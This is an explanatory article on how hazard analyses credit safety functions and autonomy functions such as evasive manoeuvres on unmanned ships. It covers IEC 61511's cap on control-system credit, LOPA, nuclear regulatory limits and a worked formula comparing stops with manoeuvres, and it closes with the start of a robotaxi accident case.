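# Crediting autonomy functions in the hazard analysis of autonomous systems

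## Hazard analysis, safety functions and the meaning of credit

A hazard analysis is a structured study of how a machine, vehicle or plant could injure people or cause other damage, and of how much risk remains with its safeguards in place. Designers do this analysis before they build the system and use the result to decide how much protective equipment it needs. Analysts take credit for a safeguard when they count it as a stated amount of risk reduction. The practice matured in chemical plants and factories, where most safeguards shut something down. Ships, cars, aircraft and mining trucks that run without a person at the controls can have safeguards that perceive a danger, choose a response and carry it out. Each industry has its own answer to how much credit such a safeguard deserves compared with a plain shutdown.

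Suppose an unmanned cargo ship is on course to hit another vessel, its normal navigation has not reacted, and two safeguards remain. Both are safety functions, whose task is to prevent or limit a particular harm. One is a simple stop, which only cuts power to the thrusters, the propeller units that drive and steer the ship. The other is an evasive manoeuvre, which tracks the other vessel, picks a new course and steers clear. It is an autonomy function because it perceives, decides and acts without a person.

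The analyst has to decide whether steering clear or cutting the power can be assumed to work better. Steering clear removes the danger, while a ship without thrust keeps gliding and may still hit the other vessel. But steering clear depends on working sensors, software, thrusters and power, and on a good choice of course, whereas cutting the power needs very little. The assumption matters because the ship has to meet a fixed limit on risk, so any risk reduction not credited to one safeguard must come from others, such as a second set of sensors, a lower speed limit or a person watching from shore. Assuming that the evasive manoeuvre is highly effective makes those additions unnecessary, but if the assumed figure is too high, the ship sails with less protection than its analysis shows.

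### From the hazard to the residual risk

Industries use much the same vocabulary for hazard analysis. A hazard is a source of harm, such as shallow water or other traffic near a ship, and harm is the injury, death or damage that can follow. Severity is a ranking of how bad the harm would be. Exposure is how often, or for how long, the hazard is present. A demand is an occasion on which a safeguard has to act. Residual risk is the risk that remains after taking the safeguards into account.

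Kvinnesland, Hoem and colleagues (2024), in *The Risk-Based Assessment Tool (RBAT) method description*, set out a 19-step hazard analysis for autonomous ships. They wrote it for the European Maritime Safety Agency at DNV, a company that sets and checks technical rules for ships. The analysts start from a single control task, for example adjusting speed while the ship manoeuvres in a harbour, and run through a list of ways it could go wrong: the action does not happen, comes too late, goes too far, or stops too soon. For each, they describe the worst credible outcome, assuming that no safeguard exists. They rate severity on a five-step scale, from negligible (a single minor injury) to catastrophic (more than one death). Exposure has three grades. It is low if the hazard is present for less than 1 per cent of the operating time and high if it is present for more than 10 per cent.

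Analysts apply operating restrictions at this point, before considering any safeguard. In one example, a harbour speed limit of five knots reduces the worst outcome of a collision with another ship to serious injuries. The limit does not reduce the severity of a collision with a rowing boat, which may still kill several of the people aboard. Radar may also fail to detect kayaks and canoes. Encounters with small boats can therefore carry a greater residual risk than encounters with ships, even though they are rarer.

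Only after this step do the analysts list the measures that could keep the unsafe condition from turning into an accident. They check that each measure is able to prevent the loss, dependable, able to survive the event that made it necessary, and independent of both that event and the other measures. If a person has to act, the task must also be manageable in the time available. A measure that fails any check gets no credit, and each one that passes them all ordinarily raises the protection by one level.

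The last comparison checks severity, exposure and strength of protection against an acceptance criterion, here a coloured risk matrix. Designers must reduce a high risk whatever the cost, and may leave a low one alone. They must make any risk in between as low as reasonably practicable, which means adding protection until the cost of adding more would be disproportionate to the benefit. The standard procedure does not estimate how often the unsafe condition arises. Kvinnesland and colleagues left this estimate out because it is difficult to put a probability on faults in software and specifications.

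Process plants do attempt that number. Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee (2025), in *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs)*, work through a flare system, which burns off gas that a plant has to release. The hazardous event is that the outlet of the gas drum stays shut when the pressure rises. Two safeguards stand against it: an instrumented function, in which a pressure sensor, a logic unit and a valve open the outlet, and a mechanical element that opens by itself at a slightly higher pressure. The pressure reaches the trigger point two to five times a year, and the plant tolerates the hazardous event at most once in 10,000 years. The analysis then has to satisfy one inequality:

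tolerable frequency ≥ demand rate × PFD of the first safeguard × PFD of the second

The probability of failure on demand (PFD) is the chance that a function does not operate as designed when needed. At two demands a year, the instrumented function may have a PFD of at most 0.005. This implies a PFD of 0.01 for the mechanical element, since 2 × 0.005 × 0.01 gives 0.0001 events a year. If the analyst instead assumes that the mechanical element opens only nine times in ten, a PFD of 0.1, the instrumented function's PFD must be ten times lower, at most 0.0005. The plant then needs a more demanding control system for the instrumented function, although only the assumption about the mechanical element has changed.

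### Integrity and effectiveness

A PFD measures integrity, which is how dependably a function operates as designed when it is needed. It does not measure effectiveness, which is the share of demands in which a function that works as designed prevents the harm. In the flare system, a function that works as designed almost always prevents the harm, because an open outlet relieves the pressure. The ship's thruster shutdown can work as designed and still fail to prevent a collision. Suppose that the shutdown operates 999 times in 1,000, but that in half of all encounters the ship is already too close for a loss of thrust to help. About half the collisions still happen, and a better relay would not change that. The risk reduction factor, which is how many times less frequent a safeguard makes the harm, is therefore about two. It would equal one divided by the PFD, or 1,000, only if the shutdown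 were fully effective.

Kvinnesland and colleagues distinguish the two as functionality and integrity. They use a separate term, mitigation effectiveness, for the grade they give the whole set of safeguards in a scenario.

Integrity and effectiveness take some care to distinguish in an autonomy function. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) describes an autonomous system as a repeating cycle of sensing, understanding, deciding and acting. Sensing and understanding produce a model of the surroundings, and errors in that model can lead to hazardous decisions. The paper also prescribes a separate analysis for decisions that would be undesirable even if the model were perfect. A ship's software may have the exact position and speed of every vessel around it and still turn the ship the wrong way. If the specification called for a turn to starboard and the software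 turned to port, the function lacked integrity. If the software followed the specification but the specified turn caused a collision with another ship, the function lacked effectiveness, although every component worked.

Failures of integrity also have different origins. Random hardware failures come from physical degradation, such as a relay sticking or a sensor burning out. Nobody can predict when a given relay will fail, but field records for many relays yield a failure rate. A systematic failure originates in specification, design or training, and recurs whenever the same conditions do. It may be latent from the first day until particular circumstances arise, so there is no comparable failure rate. Kvinnesland and colleagues add systemic failures, which arise from overlooked dependencies or from inputs with no specified response, without any individual component failing. They regard these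 as a form of systematic failure that enters with the requirements.

A duplicate controller protects well against a burnt-out circuit but does little against a flaw in the requirements, because two controllers built to the same requirements will react in the same way to the same unexpected input. When one cause disables several safeguards, engineers call this a common cause failure. Much of what can go wrong with an evasive manoeuvre is systematic. *IFA Report 2/2017e* (2017), a guide to machine controls from the German Social Accident Insurance (DGUV), attributes a large proportion of systematic faults to software, and the ship method also classes any inability to cope with waves, currents or traffic as systematic. Systematic failures therefore matter most for an autonomy function, but failure statistics help least in estimating their probability.

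### What the integrity bands mean

Standards express integrity in bands. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, and IEC 61511, its offshoot for the process industry, use four safety integrity levels (SILs). ISO 13849, for machinery, uses five performance levels (PLs), from a (least demanding) to e (most demanding). Road vehicles have a separate scale, the automotive safety integrity levels.

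The unit of measurement depends on how often the function has to act. IEC 61511, as Lundteigen and colleagues report, places a function in low-demand mode if demands come no more than once a year and in high-demand mode if they come more often. In continuous mode, the function keeps the process safe as part of normal operation. An emergency shutdown that a plant needs once a decade is measured by PFD, the probability that it fails when needed. A controller that holds a machine below a safe speed all day is measured by the number of dangerous failures per hour. For high-demand functions, IEC 61511 permits either measure and gives no guidance on how to choose.

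The SIL band figures below come from the same white paper, and the matching risk reduction ranges come from *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024), a presentation by the 61508 Association.

| SIL | Probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to below 0.1 | more than 10, up to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 0.001 to below 0.01 | more than 100, up to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ |
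| 3 | 0.0001 to below 0.001 | more than 1,000, up to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 0.00001 to below 0.0001 | more than 10,000, up to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ |

Performance levels have no PFD column, because ISO 13849 applies only to high-demand and continuous functions. DGUV gives these hourly ranges:

| PL | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ |
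| c | 10⁻⁶ to below 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ |

PL d and SIL 2 cover the same range of dangerous failure rates. The upper limit is one failure per million hours, or about one in 114 years of continuous operation.

The required SIL can depend on whether the target is expressed as a PFD or as a rate of dangerous failures per hour. In the flare example, a rise from two demands a year to twenty lowers the required PFD from 0.005 to 0.0005, which raises the requirement from SIL 2 to SIL 3. The hourly limit does not depend on the demand rate. With the same mechanical backup, it is one dangerous failure in 100 years, or about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is only SIL 1. A PFD also depends on maintenance, because a hidden fault can go undiscovered until the next demand unless the plant tests for it. With the failure rates that Lundteigen and colleagues assume, the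 instrumented function reaches a PFD of 0.005 only if the plant tests it about every 2,400 hours.

A SIL requires more than meeting a failure target. ABB, a manufacturer of industrial control equipment, lists three conditions for achieving one: sufficient hardware fault tolerance, the target failure measure, and systematic capability, which concerns how developers designed and implemented the function. Performance levels likewise combine a failure rate with requirements for software and for measures against systematic failure. The failure calculation deals with hardware, while the standards try to prevent systematic faults by prescribing how people should work.

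Neither label shows that the action was right. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2023), the current edition of the machinery standard, describes a performance level as a grade for the ability of control parts to perform a safety function under foreseeable conditions. The specification sets which function they should perform, and DGUV warns that the control parts reduce risk only if the designers defined that function correctly from the outset.

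DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023) lists what the specification of a safety function must now contain, including the triggering event, the required reaction, the intended safe state and the permitted response time. For a guard door, "door opens, drive stops within half a second" supplies most of this. An evasive manoeuvre can't be specified so simply, because the right reaction differs with every encounter. *Safety engineering approaches and system analysis methods for autonomous mobile machinery* (Tiusanen, Malm and colleagues, 2021) observes that nobody can fully predetermine the behaviour of an autonomous machine, since it is meant to adapt to a changing environment. The 2023 edition of the standard contains no specific requirements for software that uses artificial intelligence. A collision-avoidance function could in principle steer a vessel into another ship even though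 its hardware meets the PL e failure rate and is working correctly.

### Assumed, required and measured performance

Safety documents use the word performance for an assumption, for a requirement and for a measurement, often without marking the difference.

Credit starts with an assumption, because analysts have to credit safeguards at the concept stage, before anyone has chosen a supplier. Kvinnesland and colleagues let analysts credit built-in fault detection that no document yet describes, provided they are quite sure it will be there and record an assumption for the project to validate later. In their worked example, the credit for one safeguard depends on the assumption that the voyage-planning and navigation software are separate enough to keep errors from spreading between them. If that assumption is false, the analysis may not hold. In their work on assurance cases, which are structured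 arguments, with evidence, that a system meets a stated safety claim, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) define an assumption as a claim that someone asserts as true without justification.

A design requirement states how good the function has to be. For machinery it is the required performance level, which designers derive from the severity of the injury, the exposure and the chance of avoiding the danger. In DGUV's example of a paper-cutting guillotine, the knife can amputate, the operator's hands are in the danger zone more than once every 15 minutes, and the blade falls too fast to dodge, so the requirement is PL e. Designers deliberately ignore the effect of the safety function itself when they derive this level. The result is also less exact than the letter suggests. ISO acknowledges that any method of risk estimation will show variance because its criteria are subjective.

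Measured performance comes from tests or from service. Designers calculate the level of the finished control system from component data, architecture and self-diagnosis, and compare it with the required level. This calculated level is not quite a measurement, because it does not include a count of how often the machine protected anyone. Responses to real demands can provide such a count. Lundteigen and colleagues recommend that plants with frequent demands credit successful responses alongside regular tests, partly because very frequent testing wears out the equipment. For the ship, the corresponding figure would be the share of dangerous encounters that ended without a collision, which would capture integrity and effectiveness together.

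These meanings are easy to confuse because the same figure can express any of them. A PFD of 0.01 may be a guess from a design workshop, a target in a contract or the result of several hundred trials, but only the trial result is evidence about the ship.

### Why a stop became the usual safe action

Most machine hazards need energy. A press without hydraulic pressure, for example, does not close. Machine builders therefore designed their safeguards to reach the safe state by removing power, so that a power failure does no harm either. This also simplifies the analysis. DGUV explains that motors and cylinders do not count as safety-related parts if no hazard arises in the de-energised state. The calculation then includes only the failure rates of the sensor, the logic and the switch that cuts the power.

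The device that triggers a stop can also be fairly simple. Kvinnesland and colleagues point to the emergency shutdown systems of process plants, which monitor the process with their own sensors and shut it down when a critical value passes its limit. Such a system can deal with every cause of failure in the controller it guards because it does not need to know the cause. However, a safeguard that must catch wrong but plausible outputs from an autonomous controller may have to be as advanced as the controller.

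Machine safety has always involved more than stops. The examples of safety functions in DGUV's report include a robot that moves out of the way when a person enters its danger zone. But the methods for calculating integrity developed around the stop, whose effectiveness needed little thought.

The simplification fails when another force still acts after the power is off. DGUV gives the example of a load on a vertical axis, which can drop when its motor loses power, so the machine needs an additional brake or a valve that holds the pressure. Gravity also acts on an aircraft in flight and on a walking robot, which falls over if its joints go limp. A car that stops in a motorway lane can still be hit by the traffic behind it.

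A ship without thrust drifts with the wind and current. Cutting the thrusters does not depend on the software that has failed, but whether it leads to a safe state depends heavily on the operation and its phase, according to Kvinnesland and colleagues. A drifting ship may have hours to wait for a tow in open water, but only minutes near rocks. Fallback states, also called minimal risk conditions, are the states a system is designed to enter when it cannot continue normally. In Kvinnesland and colleagues' example, the chain of fallback states begins with an evasive manoeuvre and holding position. It ends with shutting down the thrusters, after which the ship is anchored or towed. McDermid and colleagues add that a loss of propulsion or communication, an ordinary failure on a crewed vehicle, is harder to handle when nobody is on board. An analyst who credits a stop on such a system has to estimate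 its effectiveness as well as its integrity, just as for an evasive manoeuvre.

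## The default credit for an ordinary control system

Most process plants have a basic process control system, which continuously keeps temperatures, flows and levels where the operators want them, and a separate safety system, which handles emergency shutdowns. Engineers often program protective actions into the control system as well, since it already has sensors and valves and can respond more gently than a shutdown. IEC 61511 allows analysts to take credit for these actions, but it limits the credit to a risk reduction factor of 10 unless the owner has designed and managed the control system to that standard.

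### Layer of protection analysis

Analysts usually apply this limit in a layer of protection analysis (LOPA), a simplified risk calculation that several chemical companies developed in the 1990s. William Bridges and Art Dowell helped originate the method and were its 2001 textbook's principal authors. *Key Issues After 30 Years of Implementing LOPA* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026) says that industry has probably carried out several million of these analyses since.

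A LOPA examines one scenario at a time, each with one cause leading to one consequence. The safety consultancy Kenexis teaches the steps in *Layer of Protection Analysis (LOPA) Participant Training*. The analyst rates the consequence and looks up the highest frequency the company will tolerate, such as once in 100,000 years for an accident that kills one person. The analyst then estimates how often the cause, called the initiating event, occurs and lists the safeguards that qualify as independent protection layers. Finally, the analyst multiplies the initiating event's frequency by each layer's PFD, as in the flare example.

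If the result exceeds the tolerable frequency, the ratio between the two is the risk reduction still needed, which often becomes the SIL requirement for the safety system. LOPA works in rough powers of ten, and analysts take most inputs from standard lists.

A safeguard counts as a layer only if it was designed for the specific hazard, is independent of the initiating event and of every other layer, reduces the risk at least tenfold, and can be audited. Staff training and preventive maintenance do not qualify. An operator qualifies only if there is an alarm in a permanently staffed place and the operator is trained to respond and has enough time to act (around 20 minutes). The usual credit is 10 for a control loop or for an operator's response to an alarm, and 100 for a spring-loaded relief valve in clean service.

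LOPA has no separate term for effectiveness. Kenexis explicitly assumes that no accident follows if a layer works as intended, and accepts a control-system action only if the action deals with the hazard completely. The assumption suits a correctly sized relief valve, but not the ship's thruster shutdown.

### Clause 9.3 and the limit of 10

Ed Marszal, president of Kenexis and a member since 1994 of the American committee that works on the standard, explains the rule with a fired heater. Liquid flows through tubes inside a firebox. If the flow stops, the tubes overheat and may burst, and in an oil refinery the contents can kill people. The safety system shuts off the fuel gas when the flow is low. Restarting takes a long time because the operators have to purge the firebox and relight the burners, so many companies delay the shutdown. This lets the control system first turn the burners down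 to a minimum fire, which keeps them lit without harming the tubes.

Minimum fire does more for the plant than a shutdown, but it gets less credit. Clause 9.3.2 of the current edition of IEC 61511 caps the risk reduction claimed for a control-system layer at 10, which corresponds to a PFD of 0.1. Under clause 9.3.3, an owner who wants to claim more must design and manage the control system to the standard. The cap depends on how the owner built and maintains the equipment, not on how sophisticated the action is. Kvinnesland and colleagues use the same cap in their method for ships.

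A credit of 10 must also be justified. Marszal requires that the components can achieve it when tested as often as the plant actually tests them, and that the owner documents the function and controls changes to it. In its guidance to the first edition, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2003) likewise wanted each claim justified by a reliability analysis or performance data, along with the procedures for modifying and maintaining the system.

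Clause 9.3.4 lets the analyst credit at most two control-system layers, or one if a control system failure starts the scenario. If the heater loses flow because a pump fails, the analyst may credit both minimum fire and the operator's response to a high tube temperature alarm, even though the alarm also passes through the control system. If the flow controller fails, the analyst may credit only one of them, probably the alarm response, because minimum fire normally uses the same flow sensor as the failed controller. Safety consultant Angela Summers, cited in Control Global's *Latest IEC 61511 second edition updates*, puts the resulting maximum total risk reduction at 100.

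Clause 8.2.2 also limits the credit for the control system as a cause of accidents. Analysts may not assume that it fails dangerously less often than 10⁻⁵ times an hour, or about once in 11 years. Most companies round this to 0.1 a year. SIL 1 begins at both limits. An analyst who assumes a lower rate is in effect claiming that an ordinary controller is at least a SIL 1 safety controller, as Kenexis points out, and the owner then has to build and maintain it as one.

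These clauses come from edition 2 of IEC 61511, published in 2016 and amended in 2017. The set that IEC (2026) put on sale in February 2026 still contained that edition. The first edition required a credit "below 10", so the revision moved the boundary only slightly. The parent standard, IEC 61508, is also in its second edition, from 2010. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for edition 3. The draft that BSI, the British standards body, has put online refers readers to separate ISO/IEC documents for details on artificial intelligence software.

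### What a higher claim saves

Suppose the heater's pump fails 0.1 times a year. A burst tube would kill one person, so the company would tolerate the accident at most 0.00001 times a year. The safeguards must then reduce the risk by a factor of 0.1 / 0.00001 = 10,000. The analyst counts two safeguards: minimum fire in the control system and the fuel shutdown in the separate safety system.

| Credit for the control system | Accident frequency before the safety system acts | Risk reduction the safety system must supply | SIL |
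|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 a year | 1,000 | 2 |
| 100 | 0.001 a year | 100 | 1 |

Both requirements lie at the top of their bands, but the Kenexis course, like many company procedures, credits only the bottom of each band: 10 for SIL 1, 100 for SIL 2 and 1,000 for SIL 3. By that convention, the plant would need SIL 3 in the first case and SIL 2 in the second. With or without the convention, the higher claim lowers the required SIL by one level.

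A SIL 2 system costs significantly more than a SIL 1 system. In the course's drawings of a typical level protection system, the SIL 1 version has one sensor and one shut-off valve, while the SIL 2 version has two of each. The owner has to buy the extra equipment and then test it for decades. Changing the control system's credit from 10 to 100 costs nothing on the day of the analysis, and the people doing the analysis often know which credit would let the project avoid buying a second valve.

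If minimum fire really fails once in ten demands, the accident frequency with the cheaper safety system is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 a year. This is ten times the target, although the worksheet shows the plant meeting it exactly. Nobody would notice the difference from experience, because both frequencies are too low to observe at one site. Bridges and colleagues report a similar temptation elsewhere in LOPA. When a calculated frequency is too high, some analysts "cook" the numbers by adding factors for the chance of ignition or of someone being nearby, whether or not these apply to the scenario.

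The example is also borderline under another rule. According to Kenexis, edition 2 requires the owner to reconsider a safer process design or a non-instrumented safeguard, such as a relief valve, if instruments alone have to supply a risk reduction of 10,000. The owner must also look again for common causes of failure. If the instruments still have to supply all the risk reduction, the owner must calculate how far they depend on one another. IEC's commentary on the changes (IEC, 2020) puts the threshold at total claims above 10,000.

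### Why the limit exists, and the case against it

The control system can cause the demand that its own protective action is supposed to meet. If a flow sensor sticks at a normal reading, the controller lets the real flow fall, and the minimum fire action does not trigger because the reading is still normal. For this reason, IEC added a note to the cap reminding analysts that the control system may also be the initiating source.

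Plant staff also change control systems often, and want to be able to. IEC's 2003 guidance lists flexibility for changes as one reason to keep the safety system separate, and warns that uncontrolled changes to the control system can increase the demands on the safety system. According to Marszal, plants generally do not apply formal change procedures to control loops, and an operator can switch a loop to manual without one. The people making the changes may not know what the risk analysis assumes. An engineer interviewed in Control Global's *IEC 61511 second edition updates* says a common problem is that nobody tells control engineers which of their loops count as protection layers.

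The remaining reason is that developers of an ordinary control system have not followed the IEC 61511 requirements against systematic failure, including software faults, so a low hardware failure rate supports only part of the claim. IEC said it set the failure-rate limit to keep people from placing high confidence in systems that do not meet the standard.

Plant engineers object that the figures are far too pessimistic, and Marszal says that someone raises this in every LOPA. A small plant might have 100 control loops. If each failed dangerously once in ten years, the plant would have ten such failures a year, and few plants have nearly that many. Marszal agrees that 0.1 a year is probably excessive for hardware, but defends it as an allowance for human error and loose management. The figure is also generic, and a company adopts it without examining the particular loop. An owner with a better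 loop can do the detailed analysis and, if necessary, bring the loop up to the standard.

The objection is stronger against the failure-rate floor than against the cap on credit. Loops run continuously, so a plant with many similar loops can collect thousands of loop-years of records. A protective action, by contrast, adds to its record only when something demands it. If a pump fails once in ten years, two decades of operation supply about two demands on minimum fire. A function that fails once in ten demands has an 81 per cent chance of working both times, so a clean record at one heater cannot justify raising the credit from 10 to 100. Pooled records from many identical heaters might justify it if nobody had altered the logic in the meantime. Even then, clause 9.3.3 would require the owner to meet the standard, so the engineers can fairly complain that good data alone does not lift the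 cap.

### How the originators judge the use of credited values

Bridges and colleagues see a major problem when analysts pick values from a list and the plant neither validates that its equipment achieves them nor maintains the equipment so that it continues to. Local conditions often matter more than the type of device. For example, a relief valve in clean gas behaves very differently from one in acid service.

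Relief valves also show how a credit can leave out the dominant failure. Companies that pooled their data for a 2015 guidebook found PFDs between 0.001 and 0.02 for the valves themselves. The chance that someone had left a nearby block valve closed, which disables the relief valve, was about 0.01 to 0.04, even with a tag in place to prevent this. The guidebook's committee decided that a relief valve with ordinary block valves should be credited with a PFD of only 0.1 until the site proves by independent audit that it makes this mistake less often, or installs something more reliable than a tag. Bridges and colleagues criticise SIL calculations for the same reason. The calculations typically include only the instruments and leave out errors such as forgetting to remove a bypass, so a function with a calculated SIL 3 may perform like SIL 1 in service.

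Some sites claim to do better than the published values. The originators find that these sites may have only about 20 years of history and may not count faults that a technician fixed before they caused trouble. The originators also see only about two near-miss reports for every loss, when they would expect 20 to 100. A good field record can therefore be partly due to poor recording.

They also warn that any single input to a LOPA is uncertain by a factor of ten in either direction, and that the errors do not reliably cancel, because the same maintenance department and managers are responsible for all the safeguards. They consider calculated frequencies below 10⁻⁴ a year meaningless. By that measure, the method cannot support the target of 10⁻⁵ in the heater example. As evidence, they compare predictions of one core meltdown per million reactor-years with the five published meltdowns in about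 9,000 reactor-years. The comparison is loose, since it sets licensing calculations of the kind made for American reactors against accidents worldwide, but the gap is several hundredfold, which is large enough to support their point anyway.

Bridges and colleagues report that, in their experience, industry has tended to overestimate risk and buy safety systems it did not need. They advise using LOPA to compare alternatives and not believing the absolute numbers. A fixed cap fits that advice reasonably well because it prevents one optimistic entry from deciding the comparison.

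### Stricter limits in British nuclear regulation

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which licenses British nuclear sites, allows less credit by default. *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), ONR's guidance for its inspectors, says that a claim for a computer-based system should generally go no lower than a probability of failure on demand of about 0.3, a risk reduction factor of roughly three, without a robust justification. ONR chose 0.3 so that even a claim of 0.1, the most credit that IEC 61511 allows an ordinary control system, clearly requires such a justification.

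The justification has two parts. The supplier shows what ONR calls production excellence, meaning good practice from the first specification to the commissioned system. People independent of the supplier then examine the finished product, preferably by different methods. If they find a significant number of faults, the site operator has to ensure those faults are corrected, re-examine the whole production process for similar errors, and then repeat enough of the independent checks to restore confidence.

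ONR considers 10⁻⁴ the lowest PFD that anyone can justifiably claim for a single computer-based safety system with current techniques, though it leaves open that better software engineering could one day support a lower figure. According to ONR, demonstrating a PFD of 10⁻⁴ with 99 per cent confidence takes about 46,000 tests with no failures. This is because a system with that PFD has a probability of 0.9999ⁿ of passing n independent tests in a row, which falls to 1 per cent at about 46,000 tests. The tests also have to resemble the demands that the system will meet in service. A research review published by ONR concluded that no single method is sufficient to estimate software reliability accurately.

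British regulators faced the question at Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in Suffolk that started up in 1995. Its designers gave a computer-based system the complete reactor protection function, covering every fault postulated in the design, and had to demonstrate the system's integrity to the regulator at the time, the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate. Its successor, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), now expects that if the most important safety functions need diverse systems and one of these is computer-based, another should work without a computer.

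ONR also tells inspectors to be wary when an operator claims combined credit for several low-integrity computer systems in one fault sequence, because it is hard to determine whether their software would fail together. All such systems in a sequence should receive a combined PFD no better than about 0.1, whereas IEC 61511 would allow two control-system layers a combined 0.01. In the heater example, if minimum fire and the operator alarm are both credited, the safety system would have to reduce risk by a factor of 100 under IEC 61511 and 1,000 under ONR's limit.

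## Does greater capability justify greater credit?

IEC 61511 limits the credit for minimum fire to 10, although turning the burners down serves a plant better than shutting off the fuel. The same approach on a ship would ignore the fact that steering clear can prevent collisions that cutting the thrusters cannot. The argument for giving the more capable function a higher credit is short:

1. A function with more possible responses prevents harm in more situations.
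2. Credit should reflect how much harm a function prevents.
3. A function with more possible responses therefore deserves more credit.

An evasive function that can also cut the thrusters can never do worse than a function that only stops, provided that it always picks the best response and everything it needs for the choice is working. It would then stop when stopping is best and do something else when that is better. The claim about capability looks almost self-evident if we assume both conditions hold. If either fails, the evasive function may pick the wrong response, which is an error that a function that only stops cannot make, although it can still act at the wrong time.

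### What a richer function has to get right

Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, compare a mobile robot's emergency stop with an evasive manoeuvre suited to the situation. To evade a person, the robot has to predict the speed and direction of that person and any other obstacles, and allow for whatever its sensors cannot detect. These judgements rest on assumptions about the workplace, many of them unstated. If the designers of a robot for an open work yard overlook a type of moving object, such as a bicycle, they may specify the wrong manoeuvre for it.

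Perception often depends on machine learning, which introduces errors. Adler and Klaes put the error rate of common classification models between 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000, even after developers apply many of the usual countermeasures. The target for a SIL 4 function is one failure in 10,000 to 100,000 demands. An error rate per classification differs from a PFD because a ship's camera sees the same vessel many times, and software can avoid an object without identifying it correctly. Still, an analyst has no reason to assume that a function built on such a model is as dependable as a relay.

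Designers also add capability for reasons other than safety. Adler and Klaes give the example of a robot that works alongside people. If it slows down only when someone is close, it gets more done than a robot that is always slow, but it does not necessarily injure fewer people. Some of the extra capability goes into productivity, and a hazard analysis should not count that part as risk reduction.

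The claim that credit should reflect the harm prevented is easier to accept, although SILs, performance levels and LOPA credits grade only integrity. By those measures, a stop that operates 999 times in 1,000 outranks an evasive manoeuvre that operates 99 times in 100, even if the manoeuvre prevents far more collisions. That is a fair reason to want more credit for the manoeuvre. But an analyst who counts the harm a function prevents must also count the harm it causes by acting unnecessarily, as when a ship swerves to avoid a false radar echo and hits a kayak.

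### The arithmetic

One formula covers both effects:

accident rate = D × [1 − (1 − q) × e] + F × c

Here D is the number of demands per hour, q is the PFD and e is the effectiveness. F is the number of needless activations per hour, and c is the chance that one of them causes harm. A function prevents harm only if it operates and its action is sufficient, so it deals with a share (1 − q) × e of demands. The bracket is the remaining share. The formula assumes that every demand would end in an accident without the function, so dividing the total accident rate by D gives the risk ratio, the measure that aviation uses to credit collision avoidance.

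All the figures in the following table are invented. A demand arises once in 1,000 hours, so D = 0.001.

| Safeguard | q | e | Demands not prevented | F × c | Accidents per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0.001 | 0.90 | 10.1% | 0 | 0.000101 |
| Evasive manoeuvre, less dependable | 0.1 | 0.99 | 10.9% | 0 | 0.000109 |
| Evasive manoeuvre, more dependable | 0.01 | 0.99 | 2.0% | 0 | 0.000020 |
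| The same, with needless manoeuvres | 0.01 | 0.99 | 2.0% | 0.0001 | 0.000120 |
| Stop, with needless stops that are equally harmful | 0.001 | 0.90 | 10.1% | 0.0001 | 0.000201 |

With a PFD of 0.1, the lowest that IEC 61511 allows for an ordinary control system, the evasive manoeuvre prevents slightly fewer accidents than the stop. With a PFD of 0.01, it leaves a fifth as many accidents as the stop. The two break even at a PFD of about 0.092, so the manoeuvre can fail to operate about 90 times as often as the stop and still prevent as many accidents. Higher effectiveness can therefore make up for a large loss of integrity.

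Needless manoeuvres remove the advantage. In the table's fourth row, the ship makes one every 100 hours (F = 0.01), and one in a hundred of them causes harm (c = 0.01). That adds 0.0001 accidents an hour, which makes the evasive manoeuvre worse than the stop. More dependable equipment would not reverse this result, because even with a PFD of zero the total would be 0.00011, still above the figure for the stop. To keep any advantage, the ship would have to make needless manoeuvres less often than once in about 120 hours, or make them less dangerous. An integrity rating for failures on demand would not account for the problem, because the function works every time the ship needs it.

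The comparison so far treats needless stops as harmless. This is roughly true for a factory press, where a needless stop mainly reduces output, but not for a car on a motorway or a ship near rocks. Adler and Klaes likewise warn that a shutdown in the wrong situation can be dangerous. If needless stops are as frequent and as harmful as needless manoeuvres, the last row applies and the evasive manoeuvre again has the advantage.

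The setting changes the effectiveness figures too. If a slow ship cuts its thrusters while the other vessel is still far away, the stop might prevent 99 per cent of collisions when it works. It would then fail to prevent a collision in only 1.1 per cent of demands, compared with 2.0 per cent for the dependable evasive manoeuvre. Extra capability therefore helps most where stopping works badly, and may not help at all in a setting like this one.

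A single value for q can also mislead, because the conditions that create demands may also disable the function. If half of all dangerous encounters happen in fog, and the manoeuvre's PFD is 0.01 in clear weather but 0.2 in fog, the average over real demands is 0.105. The manoeuvre then leaves 11.4 per cent of demands unprevented, whereas tests in clear weather would have given a figure of 2.0 per cent. Fog may also affect whatever triggers the stop, but the stop needs less information about the other vessel.

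The formula counts accidents regardless of severity. A manoeuvre that avoids a cargo ship but hits a rowing boat replaces one accident with another, possibly a worse one. An analyst would have to calculate the rate separately for each level of severity.

### A robotaxi that stopped and then moved

On 2 October 2023, a robotaxi in San Francisco could either stay stopped or pull over after a collision, and its software selected the wrong response. According to an investigation that the car's operator commissioned from Exponent, an engineering consultancy, a car with a human driver had struck a pedestrian and thrown her into the robotaxi's lane (Cruise, 2024). The robotaxi braked but hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped. Less than a tenth of a second later, it began to pull over, and it dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

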